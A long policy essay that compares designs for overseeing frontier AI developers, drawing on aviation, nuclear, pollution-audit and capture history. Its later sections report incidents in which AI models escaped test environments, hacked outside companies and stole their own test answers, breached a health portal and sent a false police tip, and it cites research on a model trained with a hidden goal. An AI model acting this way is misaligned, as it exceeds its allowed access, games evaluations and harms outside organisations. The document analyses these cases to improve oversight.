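Government testers don't depend on the companies they test for business, and they can use classified intelligence about what attackers are trying to do. They can also work inside the companies, as the SAFE AI Act proposes. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has stationed resident inspectors at nuclear plants since the late 1970s. It normally assigns at least two to each plant, gives them free access to the site and moves them after at most seven years so that they don't grow too close to the staff.

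A resident evaluator at an AI developer could notice things that a two-week test would miss, such as a cancelled safety experiment or an unreleased model with unusually broad access to company systems. Working on site also reduces the risk of theft, because the agency does not have to store copies of every developer's model weights. Setting up an enlarged CAISI, including highly secure computers, would cost $155 million to $275 million, according to the Federation of American Scientists' proposal.

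The main drawback of a single government team is that its members may share the same blind spots. The Hawley-Blumenthal bill for testing in the Energy Department partly addresses this. Biometric Update reports that the bill calls for outside assessments and blind evaluations where feasible. In a blind evaluation, testers don't know who developed the model, so they can't favour or punish the developer.

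### Company employees acting for the agency: the Boeing 737 MAX

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has long let manufacturers' employees do much of its aircraft certification work. After two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX, the FAA's acting head told the Senate in 2019 that the agency would need about 10,000 more employees and $1.8 billion to do all the work itself. Company engineers also know their own aircraft better than visiting officials do.

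For decades the FAA selected these engineers individually, and they reported to FAA staff. From 2009, a Boeing unit selected them, and they reported to Boeing managers. The unit had about 1,500 members, and an FAA office of about 45 people oversaw it. The Transportation Department's inspector general found that the FAA initially delegated 28 of the 87 certification plans for the 737 MAX to Boeing, and had delegated 79 by November 2016.

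The 737 MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, placed further forward, which could push the nose up in some manoeuvres. Boeing added software called MCAS that automatically pushed the nose down by moving the horizontal tail. The first version could move the tail by 0.6 degrees at a time, but in 2016 Boeing extended MCAS to low speeds and raised the limit to 2.5 degrees. The software relied on a single sensor that measured the angle of the wing to the oncoming air, so a fault in that sensor could set it off.

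Boeing had strong commercial reasons to present the MAX as a small change. It had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per aircraft if pilots needed simulator training. In March 2016, a Boeing pilot asked the FAA officials responsible for training to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual, and they agreed. They did not know until after the first crash that MCAS had been changed to work at low speeds. A review by international aviation authorities concluded that the FAA had known too little about MCAS to assess independently whether Boeing's work on it was adequate.

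The FAA also failed to learn of a warning from Boeing's own tests. In 2012 a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond when the system activated unexpectedly in a simulator, and judged the result catastrophic. The House transportation committee found that several of the employees who represented the FAA knew about this test, but found no evidence that they had told the agency. In a 2016 company survey, 39 per cent of these representatives reported potential undue pressure.

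Faulty sensor readings triggered MCAS on a flight in Indonesia in October 2018 and another in Ethiopia in March 2019, and the two crashes killed 346 people. In December 2020, Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. The FAA must now approve the employees a manufacturer selects as the agency's representatives and give them FAA advisers they can speak to directly. It must review a critical new system itself before delegating further work on it. Manufacturers must disclose systems that can change an aircraft's path without a pilot's command, and supervisors who interfere with the representatives face fines.

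The reform improved the rules but did not fully solve the problem of company employees reporting on their employer. In February 2024 an expert panel required by Congress found that Boeing's managers could still retaliate against these employees through pay and furloughs. In September 2025 the FAA let Boeing resume certifying some finished aircraft as safe to fly, but only in alternating weeks. FAA inspectors do the work in the other weeks, so the agency can regularly compare Boeing's inspections with its own.

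An agency could let a developer's staff run routine tests that officials have designed. The agency should do the testing itself when a model has a new ability, when its safeguards change, or when the result could delay a launch. Developers should also have to report any change that makes an earlier safety assessment out of date, since the MCAS software became more dangerous after Boeing first described it. The September accord's internal monitoring teams are weaker than the FAA's arrangement because their members have no legal duty to an agency.

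### Private auditors in Gujarat

Private assessors avoid some of these conflicts because the developer does not control their careers. But if the developer chooses and pays them, they may fear losing its business. The best evidence of how much this matters comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution and report it to the state's regulator.

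Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan tested a different arrangement in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013). They took 473 factories and randomly assigned 233 of them to new rules for two years. The others kept choosing and paying their own auditors. The new rules had four parts:

1. The researchers assigned auditors to factories at random.
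2. A central fund paid every auditor a fixed fee, high enough to cover the cost of a proper audit.
3. Staff from engineering colleges revisited a random sample of factories and repeated the measurements, a step known as a back-check.
4. In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings had matched the back-checks.

Under the old rules, auditors reported that 7 per cent of factories exceeded the limit for particles in their smoke, but the researchers' own measurements put the figure at 59 per cent. Many of the auditors' readings fell just under the limit, which suggests that the auditors made them up. Under the new rules, auditors were 80 per cent less likely to report falsely that a factory had complied. Auditors who worked under both systems were more honest under the new one, so the difference did not come from hiring better people.

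The factories under the new rules also cut their pollution, by about a fifth of a standard deviation (a measure of variation between factories). The worst polluters made most of the cuts. Honest reports helped because the regulator could impose heavy penalties, including closure. The experiment cannot show how much each part contributed, because the first three parts started together.

In a later experiment, reported in *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (2018), the same economists doubled the rate of inspections at some factories by adding randomly assigned visits, but compliance rose only slightly. The regulator's inspectors were much better than random selection at picking out extreme polluters. An AI agency should therefore assign assessors at random, but let its experts decide which models need the closest attention.

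Back-checks are harder for AI because a second tester has no simple instrument to read. Khan and the Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) stress that reliable tests are still lacking. But the agency can confirm that an assessor ran the tests it reported, and ask a second team to look for faults the first team missed.

The agency could also test inspectors by planting a fault in a model and seeing who finds it. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model with a hidden goal and asked four teams to investigate. Three found the goal. The team that failed could only query the model, while the others also had its weights and training data. This suggests that an assessor with poor access may pass a model that one with better access would fail, though a single experiment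 proves little about audits in general.

### Licensed private verifiers

In an influential proposal, *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, policy researcher Dean Ball (2025) suggests that a government commission license several competing private bodies to assess AI developers. A developer could choose to join one, follow its safety standards and submit to a yearly audit. In return, it would be protected from lawsuits by people harmed when someone else misused its model. It would lose this protection if it behaved recklessly or deceitfully, or if the private body withdrew the developer's certificate. The commission would audit the private bodies and could revoke their licences.

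Ball argues mainly that a single government regulator would adapt too slowly. Competing bodies could try different methods, including automated monitoring by AI, and specialise in different kinds of developer. They could also operate across state lines, so that states could regulate without each writing its own technical code. He objects to relying on lawsuits because judges and juries with no expertise would set the first AI safety standards.

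His scheme replaces a financial threat with a private inspection. Protection from lawsuits lowers *s*, the share of the damage that a developer bears. The public may still gain if the private body is strict, but if it is lenient, the developer has less reason to be careful than before.

The FRONTIER Act's independent verification organisations (IVOs) resemble Ball's private bodies, but the largest developers must hire one and get no such protection in the provisions described here. Fathom, a group that promotes this approach, praises the bill for licensing competing verifiers instead of fixing one testing method in law. (Ball was a fellow at Fathom when he wrote his paper.) The Washington Examiner opinion article *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate* argues for private verifiers over simply funding CAISI because the necessary tests do not exist yet and someone must invent them quickly.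 That is a good reason to pay for several teams, but those teams would not need to compete for developers' business.

The U.S. House of Representatives text contains some serious checks on IVOs. An IVO must show that it is independent of the AI industry, disclose its funding and submit its testing methods for approval. The government must revoke its licence if models it has verified turn out to have inadequate safeguards. The IVO can defend itself by showing that it found the fault and recommended an adequate repair that the developer did not carry out, which gives it an incentive to put the problems it finds in writing.

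The threat of revoking an IVO's licence is a weak deterrent when accidents are rare. Suppose an IVO has three clients, each paying $20 million a year, and finds a serious fault in one client's model. If it reports the fault, there is a 50 per cent chance that the client will switch to another IVO, an expected loss of $10 million a year. If it stays silent, there is a 2 per cent chance that an accident will expose the fault and the IVO will lose its licence and all $60 million of its yearly revenue. That expected loss is only $1.2 million, so the IVO does better by staying silent.

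In symbols, reporting pays only if:

*d × V > m × f*

Here *d* is the chance of detection, *V* is the yearly revenue that depends on the licence, *m* is the chance that the client leaves and *f* is the fee the client pays. If back-checks raise *d* to 20 per cent, an IVO that stays silent loses an expected $12 million, so reporting becomes the better choice. If the government assigns the IVOs, the client cannot leave, so *m* falls to zero and even a small chance of detection makes reporting the better choice. These figures are invented and leave out conscience and reputation, but they show why the Gujarat rules work well together.

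The bills contain these features to very different degrees:

| Proposal | Does someone other than the developer choose the inspector? | Is the inspector's pay independent of the developer? | Does anyone check the inspector's work? |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, yearly audit | No | No, though neither may have a financial interest in the other | Government Accountability Office (GAO) reports on the audit industry's independence |
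| FRONTIER Act, IVOs | No, but the government licenses them | The licensing rules do not require it | The government can revoke licences |
| Great American AI Act draft | No, but CAISI licenses them | No such rule announced | Government experts would help validate results |
| Ball's proposal | No, but the government licenses them | No such rule | Government audits the private bodies |
| SAFE AI Act | Yes, with government evaluators | Yes, for those evaluators | The sponsors are still drafting the text |
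| Hawley-Blumenthal bill | Yes, with an Energy Department programme | Yes, for government testers | Outside and blind evaluations where feasible |
| September accord | No | No | No public body has this duty |

The FRONTIER Act's rule against financial interests stops an auditor from owning shares in a developer, but an auditor also has a financial interest in keeping a client. *Congress moves at tech pace* notes that GAO must report every year on whether the audit industry remains independent. These reports should expose an industry-wide problem, but they won't show whether a particular assessment was wrong. The licensing provisions end with a power to make any other "reasonably necessary" rules, which might let officials add random assignment of auditors and back-checks. Congress should write both into the Act to avoid a lawsuit over whether officials can require them.

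Germer (2026), in *The accounting lesson Congress still hasn't applied to AI*, argues that oversight begins too late without records made at the time and independent verification. An assessor who arrives a year after a launch needs a record of what engineers knew when they approved it, not a summary the legal department wrote later.

A public agency still needs to be capable even when private organizations do the verification. The Cato Institute points out that the Great American AI Act draft would pay for government experts to evaluate and validate audit results. LawAI, a legal research group, describes CAISI's role under that draft as quasi-regulatory because CAISI would license the verifiers and run the reporting system. An agency with 33 or 44 employees could issue licences, but it would struggle to repeat many tests.

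### Regulatory capture

Regulatory capture occurs when an agency serves the industry it regulates rather than the public. The standard example is the Interstate Commerce Commission, which Congress created in 1887 to control the railways. In 1892 Richard Olney, a railway lawyer who soon became attorney general, advised a railway president against trying to abolish the commission. He predicted that as it aged it would increasingly take "the business and railroad view of things".

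In 1935 Congress gave the commission authority over trucking, which was taking business from the railways. New truckers had to show that the public needed their service, and existing carriers could object. With the commission's approval, established companies also set prices together. Operating licences had sold for hundreds of thousands of dollars, mainly because they kept competitors out, and they became almost worthless after Congress opened the market in 1980.

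The economist George Stigler turned such cases into a general theory in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971). He argued that industries usually acquire regulation for their own benefit, because a few companies with a lot to gain organise more effectively than millions of people who each lose a little. For example, a rule that costs each of 100 million customers $5 a year could give each of five companies an extra $100 million a year. The companies would hire lobbyists, while few customers would read the rule. Stigler found some support in states' weight limits for trucks, which tended to be higher where farmers owned many trucks and lower where trucks competed more with railways.

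But Stigler's theory is too easy to apply after the fact, since nearly every rule benefits some company. Even the Interstate Commerce Commission repeatedly refused railways' requests for higher prices before the First World War, and several large railways were bankrupt by the 1970s. Daniel Carpenter, who also studied the FDA's deadlines, and the historian David Moss argued in *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2014) that scholars often assume capture without proving it. They would require scholars to identify what the public interest demanded, then show that policy moved away from it towards the industry's interest and that the industry's deliberate efforts plausibly caused the change.

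Carpenter and Moss also distinguish strong capture, where the public would be better off without the regulation, from weak capture, where the industry has reduced the benefit but the regulation still helps. Abolishing an agency makes sense under strong capture but would make things worse under weak capture. They call it "corrosive capture" when an industry succeeds in weakening rules, which harms the public in a different way from keeping competitors out.

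Movement of staff between agencies and industry is a common sign of capture, but the evidence on its effects is mixed. Haris Tabakovic and Thomas Wollmann found in *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?* (2018) that American patent examiners granted more patents to firms that later hired them. Ed deHaan and colleagues found in a 2015 study that Securities and Exchange Commission lawyers who later joined law firms that defend companies had generally been tougher enforcers, perhaps to demonstrate their skill. An AI tester might similarly impress a future employer by finding a fault that the company's own staff had missed, but would have less reason to recommend delaying the company's next launch.

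### Do leading developers want to keep rivals out?

Leading developers have asked for regulation, which makes some people suspicious. Sam Altman called for a licensing agency in 2023, and OpenAI backed the FRONTIER Act in September 2026, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* (2026). Large companies can bear the fixed costs of regulation more easily than small ones. If an audit and its paperwork cost $15 million a year, they would take up 0.05 per cent of a developer's $30 billion annual budget, but 30 per cent of a $50 million budget.

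However, the text of the FRONTIER Act does not fit this charge well. Its heaviest duties apply only to "very large" developers, the companies accused of wanting them. The Act also burdens smaller rivals less than the earlier Great American AI Act draft, which would have made every "large" developer hire a verifier.

The evidence of corrosive capture is stronger. OpenAI's blueprint, which would give the government no power to block a release, and Anthropic's leaked draft both show companies trying to limit the rules that bind them. Neither document shows that the companies succeeded or acted in bad faith. The revised FRONTIER Act still includes a power to block dangerous models despite OpenAI's earlier preference, which is evidence against the idea that one developer dictated the Act.

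Rules could still favour incumbents in less obvious ways. The FRONTIER Act requires developers to incorporate "widely-accepted" industry practices into their safety frameworks. If the six largest companies define those practices, a newcomer with a safer but unfamiliar method may struggle to pass an audit. If verifiers are scarce, newcomers could also have to wait behind established clients. A requirement to monitor every user would effectively ban publishing model weights, because the developer cannot see who uses a copy. A government may have good safety reasons for such a ban, but it should defend them openly and account for the lost competition.

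### How the nuclear industry policed itself

American nuclear utilities came fairly close to policing themselves, though Sara Jacobs, a sponsor of the SAFE AI Act, argued in her office's announcement that "No industry gets to police itself". In December 1979, nine months after the Three Mile Island accident, the utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in Atlanta. Its first head was Eugene Wilkinson, who had been the first captain of the submarine *Nautilus*.

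INPO sends a team of its own staff and experienced people from other utilities to each plant about every two years. They spend roughly two weeks watching operators and maintenance crews, then grade the plant. INPO tells the utilities' chief executives the results at a private meeting, so a chief executive whose plant is badly run has to face the others. The industry's mutual insurer also uses the grades to set premiums.

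INPO criticised the management of the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years without much effect. In March 1987 the NRC shut the plant down after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then sent the utility's leaders a scathing letter blaming the company's own management, and the two top executives soon left. The political scientist Joseph Rees, who tells this story in *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), concluded that INPO's influence depended on having the NRC behind it.

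American reactors produced less than 60 per cent of their maximum possible output in 1980 and about 90 per cent by 2002, and emergency shutdowns became much rarer. INPO deserves some of the credit, but stricter NRC rules and changes in ownership also contributed. Both INPO and the NRC still failed to catch some serious problems in time. In March 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that leaking acid had eaten through the steel lid of the reactor vessel, leaving only a thin inner lining.

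INPO worked under unusually favourable conditions. Utilities knew that another accident anywhere could close all their plants. Most had regional monopolies, so they did not compete for customers and could share safety information freely. Their reactors were similar enough for an engineer from one plant to assess another plant. The NRC could also shut down a plant that ignored INPO's advice.

AI developers meet the first condition to some extent, since a disaster involving one model would bring public anger and new laws for all of them. But they compete directly, and details of how a model works are often trade secrets. No insurer has comparable influence over all the developers, and no US regulator has power over them like the NRC's power to close a facility. An AI version of INPO could spread good practice in areas such as protecting weights from theft, where companies lose little by helping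 each other, but it could not replace a regulator that can stop a release.

As part of the arrangement, INPO also shared reports with the NRC in confidence, and in 1992 a federal appeals court ruled that the NRC could withhold them from a public interest group. Confidentiality encourages candour, but it makes regulatory capture harder to detect. An AI agency could keep detailed reports confidential while publishing the number of serious faults at each company and how long the company took to fix them.

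### A checklist for staffing and inspection

A legislature can write most of these protections into the founding statute:

1. Give inspectors a legal right of access to unreleased models, internal test records, and the weights and training data where a test needs them. Nguyen and colleagues note that developers currently grant access one release at a time, under confidentiality agreements. The Washington Examiner article says that leading outside testers such as METR and Apollo Research survive on whatever access they can negotiate.
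2. Collect a levy at a rate fixed in law, and pay private assessors from the pooled money. Americans for Responsible Innovation and allied groups want audits to be both mandatory and independent. Developers can satisfy the first condition and still undermine the second if they choose and pay the auditor.
3. Assign assessors by lottery among those with the right skills. Have government staff or a second assessor repeat a random sample of the work, perhaps one assessment in five.
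4. Let the agency pay a limited number of experts well above the civil service scale, and give them enough computing power to do serious research.
5. Require staff to sell their shares in developers. For a year after they leave, bar them from working for any developer whose models they assessed. Senior American bank examiners already face a similar rule. A much longer ban would discourage good candidates, since so few other employers need their skills.
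6. Let a developer's own staff run routine tests only if they can report directly to the agency and managers cannot punish them for it.

The agency should then publish enough for outsiders to notice when the arrangement is failing:

- Assessors' results cluster just on the safe side of a threshold, as the pollution readings did in Gujarat.
- Developers switch assessors soon after a critical report.
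- One developer provides a large share of an assessor's income.
- Back-checks regularly find faults that the first assessment missed, but no assessor loses its licence.
- Inspectors learn about important changes to a model from the news or after an accident.
- The agency delegates more of its work each year while its own technical staff shrinks.

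## Starting on time and learning from incidents

An agency that starts early has to write rules for harms that nobody has seen yet. If it starts late, companies and their customers will have already built around the technology and will resist changing it. David Collingridge described this problem, now called the Collingridge dilemma, in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). American nuclear regulation was already at the late stage by 1969, when dozens of large reactors had permits.

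Collingridge advised governments to assume that they would make mistakes and to prefer decisions they could correct quickly and cheaply, because he did not expect better forecasts to solve the problem. An AI agency therefore needs its basic powers before they seem urgent, and a way to find out promptly when a model or rule has failed.

The dilemma is milder for AI models that a developer can still withdraw than for reactors, though a hospital that has reorganised its work around a model cannot easily give it up. Some of the harms are also known now, because in 2026 several developers' models broke into other organisations' computer systems.

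### Start dates in the bills

Most American bills would start with the steps that need the least preparation. The SAFE AI Act would give the commerce secretary the power to issue stop orders almost immediately. A July draft from the Office of Senator Warner (2026) would set up an AI risk board inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology within 90 days. The Hawley-Blumenthal bill would start a testing programme in the Energy Department, also within 90 days, according to Biometric Update. Its text on Congress.wiki gives the energy secretary 360 days to recommend a permanent system of oversight. Representative Nathaniel Moran's bill, the *AI Incident Reporting Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), allows 180 days for regulations that name the models and developers it covers.

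Suppose Congress passed all of them on 1 March 2027. The last column shows how much more efficient AI would have become at research by each date if a recent trend continued:

| Date | What would start | Growth since March 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| March 2027 | Stop orders (SAFE AI Act) | None |
| 30 May 2027 | Energy Department testing (Hawley-Blumenthal) and the risk board (Warner) | 2-fold |
| 28 August 2027 | Rules on who must report incidents (Moran) | 4-fold |
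| 24 February 2028 | Plan for permanent oversight (Hawley-Blumenthal) | 15-fold |
| 1 September 2028 | Most other duties, after 18 months (SAFE AI Act) | 64-fold |

The trend comes from *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026), which compared AI models with 24 human experts on eight open-ended AI research tasks. The models chose experiments and drew conclusions while a fixed coding agent ran them. Claude Opus 5.5 used computing power 2.3 times as efficiently as the best human attempt on each task, and the models' efficiency had doubled about every three months since December 2025. In symbols:

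*growth = 2^(months of delay ÷ months per doubling)*

Eighteen months would bring six doublings, a 64-fold rise. If each doubling took six months instead, the rise would be 8-fold, and if each took a year, it would be less than 3-fold.

The 64-fold figure is a poor forecast because it extrapolates less than a year of data on eight tasks to a further 18 months. Improvement on any fixed task also slows as models approach the best possible result. Even if the trend held, AI would not improve 64 times as fast, because developers would still need chips and time for large training runs. The calculation is more useful as a warning to legislators that rules written for the models of March 2027 may not suit those of September 2028. If six developers each released a major model every quarter, they would release 36 before most of the Act's duties applied.

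During the Act's 18-month wait, the new regulator would have to hire testers, draft standards and answer public comments, and developers would have to prepare. Hashim and colleagues call the wait the Act's biggest problem, but a requirement that officials rush out and then change can cost more than one that takes effect late, as owners of half-built reactors discovered after Three Mile Island.

Voluntary deadlines can come much sooner. Stan reports that the dates for the September accord came out of a meeting between the six companies and the Super Intelligence Force. The White House published them on 3 December 2026, which left the companies 28 days to hire external auditors by 31 December. But the companies' minimum internal standards are not due until 31 January, so the auditors may start work a month before there are agreed standards to audit against.

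Federal law could make the same mistake on a larger scale. Khan warns that Congress could override state laws with immediate effect, years before the federal testing centre has the methods meant to replace them. Khan also considers publication duties the most ready part of OpenAI's blueprint, because developers already publish safety frameworks that Congress could use as a template. California's experience supports this. Its law took effect about three months after the governor signed it, mainly because publishing plans and reporting incidents do not depend on a new technical standard.

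A statute could therefore start its duties in stages:

1. Immediately, developers keep detailed logs, report incidents and give government testers access, and the agency can issue stop orders.
2. After six months, developers register, publish safety frameworks and meet basic security rules for model weights.
3. After 12 to 18 months, testing standards and licensed assessors come into use.

The agency may miss its final deadline, so the statute could specify what happens if it does. In 1984 Congress gave the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) a series of deadlines for setting treatment standards for hazardous waste. If the EPA missed them, companies could no longer put the untreated waste in landfills. The EPA issued the last standards in May 1990, just as the final deadline arrived. An AI statute could likewise give government testers 30 days with every new model until the agency publishes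 its standards, so that developers, too, have a reason to want them finished.

### How aviation investigates accidents

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates every American airline accident. It can demand records and question witnesses, but it cannot fine an airline, ground an aircraft or write a rule. It publishes the probable cause and sends recommendations, mostly to the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). The transportation secretary must respond to them in writing within 90 days.

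Congress created the National Transportation Safety Board in 1967 as part of the Transportation Department and made it independent in 1975, because investigators often have to judge the department's own work. An accident might show that the FAA, which is part of the department, approved a bad design. If the investigators worked for the FAA, they would have a reason to blame the pilots instead.

The board could recommend safety changes but not require them, as a near miss in June 1972 showed. A cargo door blew off an American Airlines DC-10 over Ontario, and the sudden loss of pressure collapsed part of the cabin floor and damaged the control cables, but the crew landed safely. Within a month the NTSB recommended a safer lock and vents to relieve the pressure. The FAA accepted the manufacturer's promise to fix the door voluntarily. In March 1974 a Turkish Airlines DC-10 without all the fixes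 lost its cargo door near Paris, and all 346 people on board died.

The investigators had found the fault 21 months early, and because they published their advice, the FAA could not deny that it had been warned. But an investigator that cannot enforce its advice needs a regulator willing to act. The board's independence from the FAA also does not make it independent of the president. Trump dismissed its vice chair, Alvin Brown, in May 2025.

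An AI investigation board could be much smaller, with perhaps a few dozen permanent staff. It would need the right to freeze a developer's logs and obtain the exact version of the model involved in an incident, because a developer can overwrite both within days. The NTSB lets manufacturers and airlines contribute engineers to an investigation, but it excludes their lawyers and determines the cause on its own. An AI board would also depend on developers' engineers, and it should likewise reach its conclusions without them.

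### Reports without punishment

Accidents are too rare for an industry to learn everything it needs to know from them. On 1 December 1974 a TWA airliner hit a ridge in Virginia, killing all 92 people aboard, after its crew misunderstood how low an approach clearance allowed them to fly. Six weeks earlier a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake and narrowly missed the ground. United warned its own pilots, but the warning didn't reach pilots at TWA.

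In 1975 the FAA invited pilots to report such mistakes, but many hesitated to confess to the agency that could suspend their licences. NASA, which has no power over pilots, took over the reports in April 1976. Its analysts may phone the sender for details, but they remove the name before adding the report to a public database. The FAA waives the fine or suspension if the pilot broke the rule unintentionally, reports it within ten days and has no other violation in the past five years. The waiver does not cover crimes or accidents.

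NASA received roughly 5,000 reports a year at first and now receives about 100,000. Denmark offers clearer evidence that people report more when they are protected from punishment. In 2001 it made reports by pilots and air traffic controllers confidential and protected the people who filed them. Controllers filed 15 reports the year before the change and 980 in the first year of the new system. The number of incidents cannot have grown 65-fold in a year, so most must previously have gone unreported.

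Flying also became much safer. In *Airline safety* (2024), Arnold Barnett and Jan Reig Torra estimated that the worldwide risk of death fell from one in 350,000 passenger boardings in 1968–77 to one in 13.7 million in 2018–22, a 39-fold improvement. The reporting system cannot account for most of this, because the risk was already falling before 1976 and also fell in countries without such a system. Better engines, flight simulators and instruments that warn of rising ground all helped, and there is no otherwise identical aviation industry without confidential reports for comparison.

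Collecting reports also achieves nothing if nobody acts on them. In January 2025 an airliner and an army helicopter collided near Reagan National Airport in Washington, killing 67 people. The NTSB then found that airliners and helicopters had passed close to each other near that airport 15,214 times between October 2021 and December 2024. The FAA had the data but had not closed the helicopter route.

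An AI version would work best if individual engineers could report directly to a neutral body, as pilots do. But removing names would protect engineers less than it protects pilots, because there are hundreds of thousands of pilots, while colleagues at one of six developers could often guess who had written a detailed report. The law would therefore also need to protect engineers from dismissal.

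### Testing the reporting rules on the incidents of 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI confirmed that two of its models had escaped a secure test environment and hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. According to The Next Web's *Europe gets its AI enforcement powers on Sunday*, the models used a previously unknown flaw in another company's software to reach the internet, and stole the hidden answers to their own test. Brando Benifei, who leads the European Parliament's work on AI, complained that "we learned of it from a corporate blog".

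An OpenAI agent breached a data portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system, in June, but the government did not learn of it until September, Information Age reported in *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The prime minister said the direct effects were minor but called the incident "completely unacceptable".

Anthropic disclosed four break-ins between 30 July and 9 September. It had told its models that they were in a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. The company's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) concluded that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real. In a separate case in July, Anthropic's smaller model Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip about an unsolved murder to a Philadelphia police website. The police complained about a two-month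 delay in detecting and reporting it.

These incidents test three sets of rules. California's law has applied all year. American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) lists incident reporting among the main features of the California, New York and Illinois laws. The EU's AI Act requires developers to report serious incidents "without undue delay", and a code of practice that OpenAI and Anthropic have signed adds specific deadlines. The third set, in Moran's bill, is only a proposal.

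| | California | EU code of practice | Moran's bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time allowed once the developer knows | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in danger | 5 days for a serious cyber breach | 7 days, or less if the danger continues |
| Hugging Face | Probably not covered | Covered if it was a "serious incident" | Very likely covered |
| Medicare portal | Probably not covered | Open to the same dispute | Very likely covered |
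| Anthropic's four break-ins | Probably not covered | Open to the same dispute | Arguable, because of an exemption for tests |
| False police tip | Not covered | Probably not covered | Doubtful |

California's law would probably have missed all of them because it counts a loss of control only if someone dies or is injured. It also covers a model that deceives its developer to evade monitoring, but only if this shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. The FRONTIER Act lists similar incidents but does not require an injury for a loss of control, so it would probably have covered the Hugging Face incident. Representative Erin Houchin, who supports the bill, called that escape "exactly the kind of incident that shouldn't stay behind closed doors" in a statement published by Representative Lori Trahan's office. By late August, Representative Suhas Subramanyam was trying to add rules to the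 bill on containing models during tests (Kelley, 2026, *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*).

The EU's definition of a serious incident does not clearly cover security breaches. The AI Act defines such an incident by its results: death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. A break-in that exposes test answers may cause none of these. Yet the code of practice sets a deadline for reporting serious cyber breaches, which implies that they count. A developer could defend either reading, and in July the Commission could not have fined it for choosing the one that required no report. As The Next Web explains, the duties began in August 2025, but the AI Office had no power to supervise compliance until August 2026.

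Moran's bill has the broadest coverage. It applies when a model tries to gain unauthorised access to systems, whether or not it does any harm. It also covers near misses in which only luck or an outsider's action prevented serious harm. But it exempts behaviour that appears solely because of a test designed to produce it, if the model is not in ordinary use and would not behave similarly if it were. Anthropic's models were taking hacking tests, so a developer might claim this exemption for a break-in at a real company. Congress could prevent this by denying the exemption whenever a model affects a system outside the test. The bill might not cover the police tip at all, since the commerce secretary might not designate a small model as covered, and sending a false message is not obviously an attempt to evade control.

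Even if an incident is covered, the people it affected might not be told. Under Moran's bill, reports go to the commerce secretary, who must tell congressional leaders within 48 hours if serious harm is imminent or continuing, and otherwise within 30 days. The bill does not require anyone to tell the owner of the affected system or a foreign government. If OpenAI had recognised the Medicare breach in June, the US government could have known about it in early July while the Australian government still knew nothing. A better rule would require the developer to warn the owner of an affected system within about three days.

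The deadline is also only part of the delay:

*total delay = time to notice + time allowed to report + time to pass on the warning*

If a developer takes 60 days to notice a breach and 15 more to report it, and the victim is told 30 days after that (all invented figures), the victim learns of the breach after 105 days. Shortening the reporting deadline from 15 days to 3 saves 12 days, but searching the logs every week, so that the developer notices within 7 days, saves 53. Detection appears to be a weakness in practice. By 16 October OpenAI had published 19 cases of misbehaving agents, most of them from May or June, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents...* (2026).

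Moran's bill aims to encourage honest reporting by restricting how officials may use a report. They may act on it to prevent a danger, but may not otherwise use it to regulate or punish the developer that sent it. This protection is broader than aviation's waiver, which does not cover accidents and mainly protects individual pilots. It could also stop the agency from correcting a developer whose reports revealed a pattern of carelessness but no immediate danger. The bill should protect developers from fines for honest mistakes they report promptly, but leave the agency free to require repairs. Developers that fail to report can be fined up to $2 million a day. The bill keeps reports secret and requires no public summary, whereas NASA publishes aviation reports with names removed and California must publish an anonymised summary every year from 2027.

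### A slow rule and a fast one

A law can also fail because officials take years to define an incident. In March 2022 Congress passed a law that requires operators of critical infrastructure, such as power companies and hospitals, to report major cyberattacks within 72 hours. The duty applies only once the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency issues a final rule. The agency published a draft in April 2024 that would have covered more than 300,000 organisations, and companies objected that it was too broad. The agency then missed the October 2025 deadline for the final rule. In June 2026 Khan noted that a reportable incident still had no settled definition.

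The Transportation Security Administration moved far faster after a cyberattack in May 2021 shut down the Colonial Pipeline, which carries fuel to the eastern United States. Within three weeks it ordered pipeline companies to report cyber incidents within 12 hours. It already had the legal authority to issue emergency directives and was dealing with about 100 important pipeline operators. After companies complained, it extended the deadline to 24 hours.

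Frontier AI is more like the pipelines, because few companies would have to report. Congress could put a working definition in the statute, such as any case in which a model gains unauthorised access to an outside system, and let the agency refine it later. Some early reports would be trivial, but a handful of developers could not overwhelm the agency with them the way 300,000 organisations could.

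### Revising the rules

The early rules for genetic engineering are a good example of revision. In 1976 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds much of American medical research, issued strict guidelines for experiments that combine DNA from different organisms. Scientists feared that an engineered microbe might escape, though none had done harm. As experiments continued without accidents, the NIH relaxed the guidelines from 1979, and by the early 1980s it had exempted most experiments. It could move quickly because a standing committee reviewed the evidence and the guidelines were conditions on its grants. However, the guidelines did not bind private laboratories, and their strictness may have been one reason there were no accidents.

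An AI statute can provide for revision in three ways. It can set a review date, which makes officials look at a rule again but leaves it in force. It can require new recommendations to Congress every year, as the Hawley-Blumenthal bill would. It should also require the agency to review a rule early if two developers report the same failure, or if officials learn of a serious incident from the press.

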